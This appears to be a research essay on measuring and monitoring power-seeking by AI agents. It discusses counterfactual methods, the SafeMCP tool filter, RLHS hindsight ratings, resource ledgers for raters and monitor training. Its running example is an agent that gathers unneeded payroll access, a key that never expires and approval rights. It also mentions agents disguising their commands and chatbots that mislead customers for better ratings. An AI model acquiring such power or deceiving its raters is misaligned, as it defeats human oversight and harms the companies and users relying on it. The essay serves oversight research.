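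Researchers have a standard way to estimate what a language model would have written in a different situation. The model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, and its random choice can be described as adding random noise to each score and picking the token with the highest total. Researchers infer noise that would have led to the observed choice, change the situation, and add the same noise to the new scores. Because that noise favoured the observed token the first time, reusing it makes that token more likely in the new situation.

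*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can go wrong. In a text game, an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. The question is what it would have done if it had met a lion, in a scene where option 2 is to face the animal. The standard method makes the agent more likely to choose option 2 again, which makes a cautious agent look reckless. The method also reuses the noise from the original choice, so it has none for any extra options in the new scene.

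To solve this, they carry over the meaning of the choice instead of its label. They first classify the observed action, for example as cautious. They then estimate how likely the agent is to be cautious in the new scene, given that it was cautious in the old one. Finally, they divide that probability among the cautious options in proportion to how likely the agent normally is to pick each one. Suppose the agent would normally choose options 1, 2 and 3 in the lion scene with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and only option 2 is reckless. If the estimated probability of caution is 0.9, option 1 gets 0.9 × 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.36, option 3 gets 0.9 × 0.3/(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.54, and option 2 gets the remaining 0.1.

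Pona and colleagues tested this by altering a small model, GPT-2-XL, to write about women instead of men in 250 short biographies. The most likely profession changed in 4% of cases with their method and 40% with the standard one. In another test, they changed the last token of the prompt and had the model continue online comments. The most likely emotion changed in 2% of cases with their method and 32% with the standard one. Their method has an advantage on these tests because it aims to preserve whichever category the researchers choose, and the tests measure whether that category stays the same. When another language model chose the categories, the rates rose to 12% for the biographies and between 27% and 41% for the comments. For the MACHIAVELLI games, the paper gives only illustrative examples.

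The choice of category would greatly affect judgments about power. If a team classifies step 31 as "creates a key", the predicted agent will create a 24-hour key when no other kind is available, and the comparison will look reassuring. If the team classifies it as "secures lasting access", the predicted agent may look for another way in. We can't tell from step 31 which description is right, because the agent may have wanted lasting access or just accepted a default setting.

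### Writing the alternative by hand

Writing down what the agent should have done takes much less work. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses written alternatives to score agents on PowerSeeking Bench, a set of 112 prompts that tempt agents to gain power and then do something harmful with it. In one prompt, a user wants an urgent security update, but their account lacks permission to change the files. The agent's instructions describe security boundaries as soft targets and authorise it to break through them. Each prompt comes with a list of expected actions, such as reporting the obstacle or asking a person for authorisation.

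The LLM judge, GPT-4o, reads this list alongside the agent's run and decides whether the agent took the prohibited action, whether it gained power to do so, and whether it followed the expected course. The list makes these decisions easier because the judge can look for particular actions. But in the security example, an agent that reports the obstacle and stops has not installed the update. The written alternative is therefore acceptable, and possibly the best course, but it doesn't show the least power needed to complete the task.

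A written alternative can also be impossible to carry out. Someone might write that the backup agent should have used a 24-hour key, without noticing that the transfer took 30 hours. The rater would then see excess access that no agent could have avoided. Running the alternative once in a copy of the system would catch such mistakes.

### Predicting what a tool would let the agent do

Comparisons can also cover what an agent could do in the future if it got a certain tool. Wang and colleagues built a filter that makes this kind of comparison while an agent is working. It runs on a server that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to software. They define an agent's power as the set of actions available to it in a given situation. This definition suits software tools well, but it leaves out influence over people, and it treats an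 account with $10 the same as one with $10,000 if both offer the same actions.

When the agent asks to use a tool, the filter predicts the resulting situation and sorts it into one of three classes. An "unsafe" situation is already a catastrophe or leads inevitably to one. In a "critical" situation, nothing has gone wrong, but the agent has an available action that could cause a catastrophe. Everything else is "safe". The filter blocks the request if it predicts an unsafe situation. Otherwise, it lets the agent proceed but removes the tools that would be dangerous at the next step. In effect, it tries to let the agent gain the power it needs without the excess. For example, an agent may need an administrator's account that also lets it turn off the firewall. The filter lets the agent keep the account but removes the tool for turning off the firewall, and the agent opens only the port it needs.

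On PowerSeeking Bench, the filter reduced prohibited actions for all three agents tested.

| Agent | Runs without the prohibited action, before → after | Runs that followed the expected course, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 37% → 92% | 17% → 35% |
| Gemini Flash | 57% → 97% | 12% → 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% → 88% | 13% → 19% |

Wang and colleagues call the figures in the last column utility. Taking tools away raised the agents' utility, probably because the expected course is often to report an obstacle or ask for permission, which an agent is more likely to do when it can't bypass the obstacle. Another filter, Qwen3Guard, prevented every prohibited action, but the agents then followed the expected course in at most 7% of runs.

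The agents had instructions that encouraged them to break rules, so the rates are weak evidence of how often agents seek power in normal use. Most of the scoring depends on GPT-4o. Two of the paper's authors checked its verdicts by hand on samples from two other benchmarks. On one, ToolEmu, they agreed with its safety verdicts in 98% of 144 cases, although kappa was only 0.66 because unsafe cases were rare.

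The predictions are sometimes wrong. In one task, an agent had to email a property manager named Jason a record of who had used a door. When the agent searched the guest list, the filter predicted that the search would return two clearly distinct people called Jason, so the filter removed no tools. The real list contained several similar entries with confusing email addresses. The filter caught the problem one step later, when the agent tried to send the record to one of them. A rater who saw only the first prediction would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

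A rater's screen could show predictions like these as a list of what the agent could do with and without a tool. They would be cheap, since the small model that makes them cost about two cents over 382 steps. But a rater would need to know how often they are wrong, and Wang and colleagues tested them only as a filter, without showing them to people as evidence.

### Rating an action after its simulated consequences

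Raters who judge an action immediately have to guess its consequences, and the agent can influence their guess. If the backup agent calls its permanent key "temporary access for the transfer", a rater may expect the company to remove the key soon. Developers who then train the agent to get better ratings reward it for reassuring raters.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, identify the same problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model to give answers that people rate highly. Their solution is to simulate what happens next and show it to the evaluator before asking for a rating. They express the difference as two expected values:

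- foresight value = expected benefit, given what the evaluator believes after talking to the AI system
- hindsight value = expected benefit, given what a separate model of the world predicts

The AI system can raise the first value without helping anyone, because what it says can change the evaluator's beliefs. The second value doesn't depend on what the system says about the outcome, provided that the world model isn't given the conversation. The world model may be inaccurate, and may even be the same model as the AI system, but its errors don't depend on what the system told the user, so the system can't improve its rating by making the user more optimistic.

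The simulation has to run far enough into the future. If it covers N steps, the error in comparing two courses is at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ, between 0 and 1, is how much each step counts relative to the one before. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.9, the error could be as large as 3.1 after 10 steps, out of a possible total of 10, but only 0.05 after 50. This depends on the assumption that later events matter less. For an unused key that an agent might exploit two years later, the formula can report a small error simply because it gives the second year almost no weight.

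### A test with shopping advice

Liang and colleagues tried their method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, a chatbot knew the features of three products, and a simulated customer had to ask about them. After the customer decided, the simulation revealed whether the purchase met the customer's requirement. The evaluator then compared two interactions and chose the better one. The researchers collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each task, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played both the customer and the evaluator.

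The score for real benefit to the customer was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $1,860 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,438 would get 0.77.

In one set of simulations, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings got an average satisfaction score of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' average benefit was −0.71. Training on ratings given after the outcome lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised the benefit to 0.18. When the researchers replaced the world model with the chatbot's own, much smaller model, the benefit was still 0.12. This supports the argument that the simulation doesn't have to be very accurate, at least where the outcome is as simple as whether a television has a certain feature.

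The researchers then had 200 people use the chatbots, half with each version. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after making their decision, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 |

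People were similarly satisfied with the two chatbots at first. Their satisfaction differed only after they learned the outcome, as did their regret about the decision. A team that had collected only the first rating would have concluded that the chatbots were equally good.

The participants tested the finished chatbots but did not supply the training data. To check that the simulated evaluator was a fair substitute, Liang and colleagues asked 30 people to judge each of ten scenarios, and the majority judgment matched the model's in all ten. This is encouraging, but with only ten scenarios, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 74%.

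### From television sets to access keys

To apply this to power, a team could simulate the month after the backup run, starting from the actual permissions when the run ended, and show the rater what the agent can open by the end of that month. The agent's claim that the key was temporary would not affect the result.

The separation is less complete for agents than for a shopping chatbot, though. The chatbot can't change the products it describes, but an agent changes the world that the simulation starts from and may also write some of the records describing it. If an agent had disguised its commands, as some did in the OpenAI test that METR investigated, a simulation based on those records would include the false information. The simulation should therefore start from a direct inspection of accounts and permissions wherever possible.

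A simulation can also omit whatever the agent did not disclose. Liang and colleagues describe a customer who wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on simulated outcomes recommended one for $950 and called it the only suitable option, although another cost $770. The customer learned only that the dishwasher had adjustable racks, and so had no reason to complain. Similarly, if a simulation of the backup run shows only that the new backups work, the rater will be satisfied and will never see the payroll access.

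### Good luck and bad luck

Seeing an outcome can distort raters' judgement of the decision that preceded it. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, described decisions to students and varied the outcomes. In one case, a surgeon operated on a man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. The students rated the surgeon's thinking as better when the patient lived than when he died, although the surgeon had known the same facts in both versions. Many students also agreed that outcomes should not affect such judgements.

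Two simulated futures could follow step 44. In one, the company loses its data and the agent blocks the recovery, while in the other, nothing goes wrong and nobody needs the backups. The agent has the same power in both, because power is an ability and the agent can block a recovery whether or not one is needed. Outcome bias would lead raters to flag the step only in the first future.

Showing raters some outcomes can still help. In the shopping study, the outcome revealed a fact that was already true when the customer decided, such as whether the television had the right resolution. Whether the permanent key still works next month is also mostly settled by the end of the run, so showing it corrects a mistake, but whether the company loses its data is luck.

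One way to reduce the effect of luck is to show raters several simulated futures instead of one. If the agent's access causes visible harm in 5% of futures, a single simulation will look harmless 95% of the time. With 20 simulations, the chance of seeing at least one harmful future is 64%, and with 60 it is 95%. Raters would also see how rare the harm was, so one dramatic story would be less likely to dominate their judgement. This should reduce outcome bias, but it can't correct an error that all the futures share. If the simulator wrongly assumes that the company cancels every key at the end of a project, none of the 60 futures will show the harm a leftover key could cause.

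Even a perfect set of simulated futures measures how often the agent would use its power, not how much power it has. A trustworthy agent with access to everything might do no harm in any of those futures. A better way to measure power would be to simulate the agent trying to read the payroll, and then the company trying to stop it. If the agent succeeds and the company fails, the rater has direct evidence of the agent's power, regardless of what the agent would choose to do.

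### Seeing one course or two

Showing two courses of action together changes how people weigh them. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked people how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one offered more for the smaller dictionary, $24 on average against $20. People who saw both offered more for the larger one, $27 against $19. Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they have something to compare it with, whereas anyone can judge a torn cover.

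Many facts about an agent's power are hard to judge on their own, like the number of entries in a dictionary. A rater may not know whether $4,800 is a lot to spend on storage, or whether keys normally expire. An alarming command name is easier to react to, like a dictionary's torn cover. Showing the agent's purchase beside one for $400 gives the rater something to judge the amount against, which is the best reason to expect comparisons to help. But comparisons may also make small differences seem important. A rater who sees a 26-hour key beside a 24-hour key may label the extra two hours as excess, though nobody would have noticed them in a single run. Labels from single runs and labels from pairs therefore shouldn't be counted together without some check that they mean the same thing.

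Whoever chooses the second course of action also influences the raters' answer. The agent's $4,800 storage purchase seems reasonable beside an alternative that buys $4,500 of storage, but looks like hoarding beside one that buys $400. A company that wants its agent to pass could choose a wasteful alternative and call it normal practice. A critic could do the same with one so frugal that no real administrator would follow it.

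The wording around the comparison can bias judgments in the same direction. The judge's instructions for PowerSeeking Bench introduce the run as "a critical security incident" and describe the prohibited action before showing what the agent did. Wang and colleagues mainly ask the judge whether particular actions occurred, so the wording may have little effect there. It would have more effect on a person deciding whether step 44 went too far. The team can reduce its own influence by having someone else write the baseline, with the reasons for each permission, and fixing it before the run. Raters can then reject the baseline, for example if they think the transfer did need a longer key, instead of expressing that disagreement through their label for the agent.

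## Keeping a running ledger of resources

Once someone has written down what a task requires, the interface can keep that baseline in front of the rater for the whole run. A resource ledger does this with a table of what the agent has acquired, released and still holds, with a row for each kind of resource. For resource k at time t,

holding_k(t) = opening holding_k + acquired_k(t) − released_k(t)

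excess_k(t) = holding_k(t) − need_k(t)

Here, acquired and released are running totals since the run began, and need is what the task requires at that moment.

Code can work out the holdings from receipts and permission logs, but a person has to supply the need. The first formula also helps catch errors in the logs. If they list two new accounts and one deletion, the agent should hold one account. If an inspection finds two, either the deletion failed or the logs omit an account.

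### The backup run as a ledger

Suppose the backup agent starts with nothing, and the storage provider deducts its $400 only after the move ends. Just after the agent deletes the temporary account at step 57, the ledger would look like this.

| Resource | Acquired | Released | Held | Needed | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage credit | $4,800 | $0 | $4,800 | $400 | $4,400 |
| Access grants | 2 (old backups, payroll) | 0 | 2 | 1 (old backups) | 1 (payroll) |
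| Access keys | 1 | 0 | 1, with no expiry date | 1, valid for 24 hours | All access after 24 hours |
| Approval rights | 1 (backup changes) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Accounts | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The ledger's row for keys has to record how long the key lasts, because a count alone would show that the agent holds one key and needs one, with no excess.

The ledger also has to update the agent's need during the run. When the provider deducts its $400, the agent's holding falls to $4,400 and its need for credit falls to zero, so the excess is still $4,400. If the need column stayed at $400, the excess would wrongly drop to $4,000.

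A rater shown only step 44 sees an administrator agree to a request. With the ledger alongside, the rater also sees that the agent already has payroll access and a key that never expires, without having to remember steps 15 and 31. The ledger also automatically subtracts resources the agent releases, whereas raters who score one scene at a time have to remember to record those releases.

The accounts row ends with no excess, although the agent may not have needed the temporary account it held until step 57. A rater who sees only the final holdings would miss this, so the table needs another column for the highest excess so far.

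Excess can appear even when the agent does nothing, such as when it keeps a borrowed administrator's password after a job ends. The agent still holds one password but now needs none, so the ledger shows an excess of one. The agent hasn't gained power, but the company would probably want to know about the excess. Raters should therefore be told whether to judge gains or excess.

### Why raters need the total

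A rater who saw every purchase, grant and deletion could in principle work out the agent's holdings without a ledger. But research on stock-flow failure, the difficulty people have in working out a total from what is added and removed, suggests that many people would get them wrong. Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000) showed graduate students a picture of a bathtub and graphs of the water flowing in and out, and asked them to sketch how the amount in the tub changed. The patterns were simple, but fewer than half of the students got it right.

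In *Why don’t well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) gave 173 graduate students, all of whom had taken calculus, a graph of how many people entered and left a department store in each of 30 minutes. Nearly all could find the minute when the most people entered (96%) or left (95%), but only 44% could tell when the store was fullest, and 31% when it was emptiest. The store keeps filling as long as more people enter than leave, so it is fullest when the two lines cross. The most common mistake was to choose the minute when arrivals exceeded departures by the most, which is when the store is filling fastest.

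Presenting the flows differently didn't solve this. Another 271 students received a shorter, 12-minute version as a line graph, bar graph, table or written description. In this version, the store filled fastest in minute 2, when 10 people entered and 5 left. But arrivals exceeded departures until minute 6, so the store was fullest after that, with 12 more people than at the start. With the table, 54% of students found the fullest point and 45% the emptiest. Students did best with the bar graph, at 69% and 55%, but its advantage over the line graph could be due to chance.

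An incentive to answer correctly made little difference either. Cronin and colleagues told 32 undergraduates that they could leave an hour-long session as soon as they had answered everything correctly. On the first attempt, 16% found the fullest point, compared with 19% of the 37 students who had no such incentive. The experimenters then told the 32 students which answers were wrong and let them try again as often as they liked, but about a fifth still hadn't found the fullest point when the hour ended.

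In the simplest test, 37 undergraduates had to write down how many people were in a store after each of five minutes. The store started empty, and every minute ten people entered and five left. The correct answers were 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. Eighteen students got it wrong, and most of them wrote 5 every time.

Cronin and colleagues argue that people expect a stock to follow the same pattern as its flows. To test this, they asked 282 graduate students to draw the number of people in a store from graphs of arrivals and departures. Only 54% drew the right pattern, and 71% of the wrong drawings copied the shape of arrivals or of arrivals minus departures.

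A rater who reasons this way could misjudge an agent that is acquiring less than before. Suppose an agent gains five permissions in its first hour, two in its second and one in its third, and gives none back. Its gains shrink each hour, but the total it holds rises from five to seven to eight.

None of these experiments gave people the running total, so they don't directly show that a ledger helps. They do show that people are good at finding the highest point of a line on a graph, which suggests that most raters could find an agent's largest holding if the interface plotted it. The benefit also depends on how many changes a rater has to track. Few raters would miscount two accounts and one deletion, but an agent that works for weeks might acquire and release hundreds of permissions.

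### Judging purchases separately or together

Raters also have to think of the total as relevant. *Choice Bracketing* (Read, Loewenstein and Rabin, 1999) distinguishes broad bracketing, in which people consider the consequences of a series of choices together, from narrow bracketing, in which they consider each choice in isolation. The paper reviews research on many kinds of decisions and concludes that broad bracketing generally leads to better choices, but that people often fail to do it when they could.

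For example, suppose a coin toss pays $200 for heads and costs $100 for tails. A single toss has an even chance of losing money, so someone who considers it alone may refuse. But over 100 tosses, the chance of a net loss is less than one in 1,000. A person who refuses each toss separately has turned down a very good series of bets.

*Revealing choice bracketing* (2024) measured how common each approach is in more recent experiments, where participants chose investments, divided money between people, or shopped for goods whose value the experimenters had set. Between 40% and 43% of participants made choices consistent with narrow bracketing, compared with between 0% and 16% for broad bracketing. Many participants' choices fitted neither pattern exactly. After an adjustment for how precisely each model predicts behaviour, narrow bracketing best described 74% of participants and broad bracketing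 13%.

These people were making their own choices, while raters judge someone else's, but the same habit could affect power labels. Suppose the backup agent had bought its $4,800 of credit in 60 purchases of $80. A rater who considered each purchase separately might well decide all 60 times that $80 was not excessive. The ledger would show that the agent had enough credit after the fifth purchase and that every later one added to the excess.

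However, Read and colleagues argue that narrower bracketing sometimes leads to better decisions, and labelling single steps could be such a case. If the agent copies an ordinary file at step 45 while the ledger beside it shows four kinds of excess, the rater may flag the copying. It would help to ask raters separately whether the step changed what the agent holds and whether the agent now holds more than it needs.

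### What the rows leave out

At the end of the backup run, the agent has $4,400, one access grant and one approval right more than it needs, and a key that lasts too long. Adding these together would be meaningless, because the total depends on the units. Suppose one agent has $5 too much and no unneeded approval rights, while another has no spare money and three unneeded approval rights. If money is counted in dollars, the first agent's total is 5 and the second's is 3. If it is counted in hundreds of dollars, the first agent's total is 0.05, and the second appears to have more power.

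A rater can still rank two ledgers without weighting the rows if one shows at least as much excess in every row and more in at least one. This works only if each row specifies which resources it counts. If a row gives only the number of access grants, access to the payroll and access to the canteen menu each count as one.

Combinations are a bigger problem. No row of the ledger shows what the payroll access, the permanent key and the approval rights let the agent do together, though the ledger makes the combination easier to find. By the end of the run, the agent holds the credit, an account, two access grants, a key and an approval right. These six items form only 20 sets of three, far fewer than the 60 steps do, so a rater could look through them all. But the rater still has to recognise which set is dangerous. Once somebody has, the team can add a row for it, with code that checks whether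 the company can still withdraw each kind of access by itself.

The first formula also assumes that an agent no longer has what it has released, which is true of money but not of knowledge. An agent can tell someone a password and still know it, or delete the file that contained it and keep a copy in its notes. If the company changes the password, the agent loses its access without releasing anything. A ledger of knowledge would need to record who has each item and whether it still works.

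Goodwill is even harder to record in the ledger. After agreeing to the change at step 44, the administrator may be more willing to agree to the next request, but no receipt or permission log will show this. The ledger could list the requests that people have granted, though ten approvals might mean either that an administrator trusts the agent completely or that the agent made ten sensible requests.

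Resources that an agent holds through others can disappear from the ledger. Suppose the backup agent transfers its spare $4,400 to a second agent that follows its instructions. The ledger records a release and the excess falls to zero, although the first agent still controls how the money is spent. Accountants deal with a similar problem by combining the accounts of a company and the businesses it controls. A team could combine the ledgers of all the agents and accounts that one agent controls, but it would first have to decide which ones those are, which is itself a judgement about power.

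### Numbers beside a path

A number on the screen can influence people's judgements even if nobody tells them to use it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simple driving game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). A van moves around a grid. An ordinary move subtracts one point, and a coin adds one. Reaching the destination adds 50 points and hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either one ends the game. Participants learned these rules and then compared pairs of paths, each up to three moves long.

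There are several ways to decide which path is better. Write r_t for the points from move t, V*(s) for the most points a player can expect to earn from position s onwards, and Q*(s, a) for the most the player can expect after first making move a. Then

- partial return = Σ_t r_t
- regret = Σ_t [ V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t) ]
- change in expected return = Σ_t r_t + V*(s_end) − V*(s_start)

Partial return is the number of points earned along the path. Regret is how much the player gave up by making those moves instead of the best ones, so lower is better. The change in expected return counts both the points earned and how much better or worse the van's position has become.

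Suppose the van is four moves from its destination. The best possible score is 47, because the van makes three moves at −1 each and then gets the 50 points. On one path the van drives straight towards the destination, and on the other it collects three coins, which offset the points it loses by moving.

| | Straight ahead | Coins |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 | 0 |
| Most points still available | 50 | 46 |
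| Change in expected return | −3 + 50 − 47 = 0 | 0 + 46 − 47 = −1 |
| Regret | 0 | 1 |

Someone who judges by partial return will prefer the coins, while someone who judges by regret will prefer driving straight ahead. The change in expected return is regret with the sign reversed when every move has a predictable result, but the two differ when luck is involved. Suppose someone pays $2 for a lottery ticket with a one in 1,000 chance of winning $1,000, and wins. The partial return and the change in expected return are both $998. The regret is $1, because the ticket was worth $1 on average when the person bought it.

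A ledger's record of what the agent has acquired resembles partial return, since both count gains so far. Its excess column is closer to regret, since both compare what the agent did with a better alternative.

In their first experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked people which path showed better behaviour, without telling them to use any statistics shown. While choosing, 39 people saw each path's partial return, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither. All of them had seen both statistics while practising, so the groups differed only in what was on the screen when they chose. Displaying either statistic made people more likely to choose the path it favoured (p < 0.01 in both cases).

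The researchers then tried other ways of influencing people. This table shows how often the choices matched each statistic, first in the control group and then in the group they tried to influence.

| What the researchers did | Choices that fitted partial return | Choices that fitted regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed the statistic | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Taught people to use it | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
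| Taught it, then switched to another game | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Reworded the question | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

The figures in the first row may exaggerate the effect of the display, because the groups didn't compare the same pairs of paths. One path ended early, at the destination or at a sheep, in 46% of the pairs shown to the partial-return group, 41% of those shown to the regret group, and 21% of those shown to the control group. Raters may find it easier to agree about such pairs, whatever is on the screen. In the later experiments, every group compared the same pairs.

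In the second experiment, the researchers taught people to calculate one of the statistics, gave them practice with feedback, and then asked directly which path scored higher on it. Each group had ten people, who saw no statistics on the screen during the final choices. Both groups moved significantly towards the rule they had learned.

The third experiment used the same training but switched to a game with a spaceship and different rewards before the final choices. People who had learned partial return still used it. Training in regret had no effect on choices in the new game, possibly because the training was tiring. The regret group reported more difficulty concentrating than the partial-return group (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale) and less confidence in its ability to work out the statistic. There was also less room for improvement, because the control group's choices already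 fitted regret 73% of the time.

In the fourth experiment, three groups of nine people differed only in the question they were asked. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices towards partial return (p < 0.05). Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. The researchers discarded the answers of 33 of the 60 people they recruited because those people had misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention.

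A final version added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so regret and the change in expected return were no longer equivalent. The question about decision-making again had no significant effect. Another question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to favour the change in expected return but significantly moved choices towards regret. A team that asks raters whether an agent "ended up with too much" therefore can't assume they will answer the question it intended.

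Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also used the choices to teach a computer the rules of the game. The computer usually learned rules that led to better driving when people's choices followed the statistic that the learning method assumed, except in the group trained in partial return in the original game. Most pairs compared two paths of three moves each. Adding one point to every move would add three points to both paths and leave the choice unchanged, so the computer couldn't learn from these pairs whether a move loses or earns points. The results improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons in which one path reached the destination early.

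### When the ledger calculates power

The researchers could display partial return and regret because they had invented the game and knew the value of everything in it. Teams that label power have no such list of values, so they ask raters.

A power score at the bottom of the ledger can mislead raters if it leaves out a kind of power. Suppose the score adds one point for every $1,000 of excess credit and one for each unneeded access grant, but leaves out approval rights. It then doesn't change when the agent becomes sole approver at step 44. A rater who might have noticed the problem without the score may now conclude that nothing important has happened.

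The driving experiment gives a rough idea of how many judgements such a score could affect. If participants simply followed the displayed statistic in some choices and otherwise chose as the control group did, they must have followed it about half the time to produce the published percentages (52% for partial return and 45% for regret). The true share could be lower, since the groups compared different pairs. People who care about power may also resist a score that seems wrong to them. But the participants in the driving game weren't told to use the statistic.

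If raters' labels follow a formula on the screen, the labels will have the same gaps as the formula, which defeats much of the purpose of asking people. The team may not notice, because the labels will agree with the formula's score when the two are compared. The same circularity arises when annotators check a model's answers after seeing them.

Raters may follow a rule even when they have doubts about it. After the second experiment, the researchers asked the trained participants how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"). The average was 6.3 among those who had learned regret and 4.2 among those who had learned partial return. Yet about three-quarters of the choices in each group fitted the rule that group had learned, so the difference in agreement was not visible from the choices alone.

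Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this kind of influence as useful. They aim to change how people express their values without changing the values themselves, so that the answers fit the assumptions of the method that learns from them. That is reasonable in a game where everyone has learned what a coin is worth and the researchers can check the result against the game's real rules. When raters judge power, their answers could be consistent but all wrong in the same way, and there are no such rules to check them against.

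The best reply to this objection is that a ledger can list what the agent holds, without calculating power, and leave the rater to decide how much it matters. Somebody can verify an entry like "One key to the backups, with no expiry date" without deciding whether the key is more important than $4,400. Designers should avoid colours and rankings that turn the list back into a score.

This reply is only partly right. Whoever chooses the rows is deciding what counts as power, and a ledger with three rows for money and none for approvals will draw raters' attention to money. Someone also has to judge what the task required in order to fill in the excess column. The driving experiments don't show that a plain list is neutral either, because the people who saw the partial return saw its components and the total together.

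But raters can dispute a list more easily than a score. Someone who disagrees that the move needed only a 24-hour key can find that entry and correct it, whereas a score of 5.4 doesn't show which judgment to dispute. The interface can also leave the need column blank until raters enter their own estimate, and include an empty row for anything the designers forgot. In the backup run, a rater could use that row to note that the agent can now block a recovery.

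## What a model learns from labels made under each display

Teams often collect labels to train a model. The model may be a judge that labels new runs, a monitor that watches an agent at work, or the agent itself. In each case, training rewards the model for matching raters' judgments about power, which may differ from the power an agent gained. The model's errors depend on how the information it sees differs from what the raters saw.

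### When raters saw less than the model

Suppose raters label 1,000 backup runs after seeing only the agents' final messages, and a team uses these labels to train a judge model on the full logs. Some agents gave themselves access to payroll, but none of their messages mentioned it, so raters labeled those runs harmless as often as the others. The payroll access appears in the logs, but the judge learns to ignore it because it didn't affect the labels.

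Let τ be an agent's whole trajectory and D(τ) be what the display shows of it. The raters' label is then h(D(τ)), where h is the way raters turn what they see into a label. A judge trained on whole trajectories learns to predict h(D(τ)), so it repeats the mistakes raters make when the display leaves something out, even though its own input includes the missing information. Testing the judge on more labels from the same display won't reveal these mistakes, because those labels contain them too.

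Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early example from robotics. Evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed, from the camera's angle, to be holding it, so the evaluators gave positive feedback for the wrong behaviour.

Raters can also overlook evidence that is on the screen. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this for comparisons between two options:

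log-odds of choosing the better option = default tendency + attention × true difference

If raters have no default tendency, a true difference of 4 that is hard to notice (attention of 0.1) and a true difference of 0.4 that is obvious (attention of 1) both give log-odds of 0.4, so raters choose the better option 60% of the time in either case. We can't tell from the labels alone whether two runs differ slightly in power or differ greatly in a way that few raters noticed.

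Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Suppose raters compare three runs, 100 times for each pair, and choose the run in which the agent gained more power. Run A has the largest gain and C the smallest. A's gain is hard to spot, so A beats both B and C by only 52 to 48, while B beats C by 62 to 38. The majority is right about every pair. But the Bradley–Terry model, the standard method for turning comparisons into scores, ranks runs by total wins when every pair appears equally often, so it puts B first, with 110 wins to A's 104. More comparisons with the same pattern of attention would make the wrong ranking more certain.

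### When raters saw the ending

Suppose raters read complete runs, but the team wants a monitor that can react during a run. At step 31, the agent creates a key that never expires. The monitor's input stops there, so it doesn't include what the agent later does with the key. Out of 1,000 steps that look identical to this one, raters labelled 30 as power gains because they saw the agent keep the key for later use.

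The monitor has to give all 1,000 steps the same score, p. If training minimises the squared gap between score and label, the total error is

30 × (1 − p)² + 970 × p²

The total squared error is smallest at p = 30/1,000, or 3%. It is 30 for a score of zero, 29.1 for a score of 3%, and 250 for a score of 50%. Log loss, another common training objective, is also smallest at 3%.

The 3% is a correct estimate of how often such a key leads to a gain, but it doesn't identify which 30 keys do. More training data wouldn't change that, for the same reason that no rater can get below a display's error bound. Showing the monitor more of the run would help. If 100 of the keys belong to accounts with unneeded access to payroll, and 25 of the 30 gains come from those keys, a monitor that also sees step 15 can learn a risk of 25% for them and about 0.6% for the rest.

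*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a missing ending matters for a safety monitor. A language model labelled partial runs as safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe, and summarised how each run continued. The researchers trained their monitor to predict that summary before giving its verdict. They compared it with a version not trained to predict, and with one that received a summary of the true continuation, which no monitor could have in practice. The table gives the share of attacks that still succeeded on two benchmarks of long tasks.

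| What the monitor used | AgentLAB | LPS-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| The run so far, without training in prediction | 14.3% | 21.1% |
| The run so far and its own prediction | 8.8% | 7.5% |
| The run so far and the true continuation | 6.3% | 5.3% |

A prediction contains no evidence beyond the run so far, so the large improvement from the first row to the second suggests that the simpler monitor had left evidence unused. The gap between the second and third rows, about two percentage points, better indicates how much not knowing the ending lowers performance. That gap could be larger for power, since an unused key may not matter until months after the run.

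### The same runs with two sets of labels

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, studied task failure rather than power. They trained monitors on two labellings of the same behaviour, drawn from 2,183 runs by web agents built on five models. In one labelling, every step of a failed run counted as failing, while in the other, steps counted as failing only from the first serious error that the agent never corrected. An LLM judge found this error by reading the complete run. On 150 runs that people also labelled, 80% of the judge's choices were within one step of the human choice.

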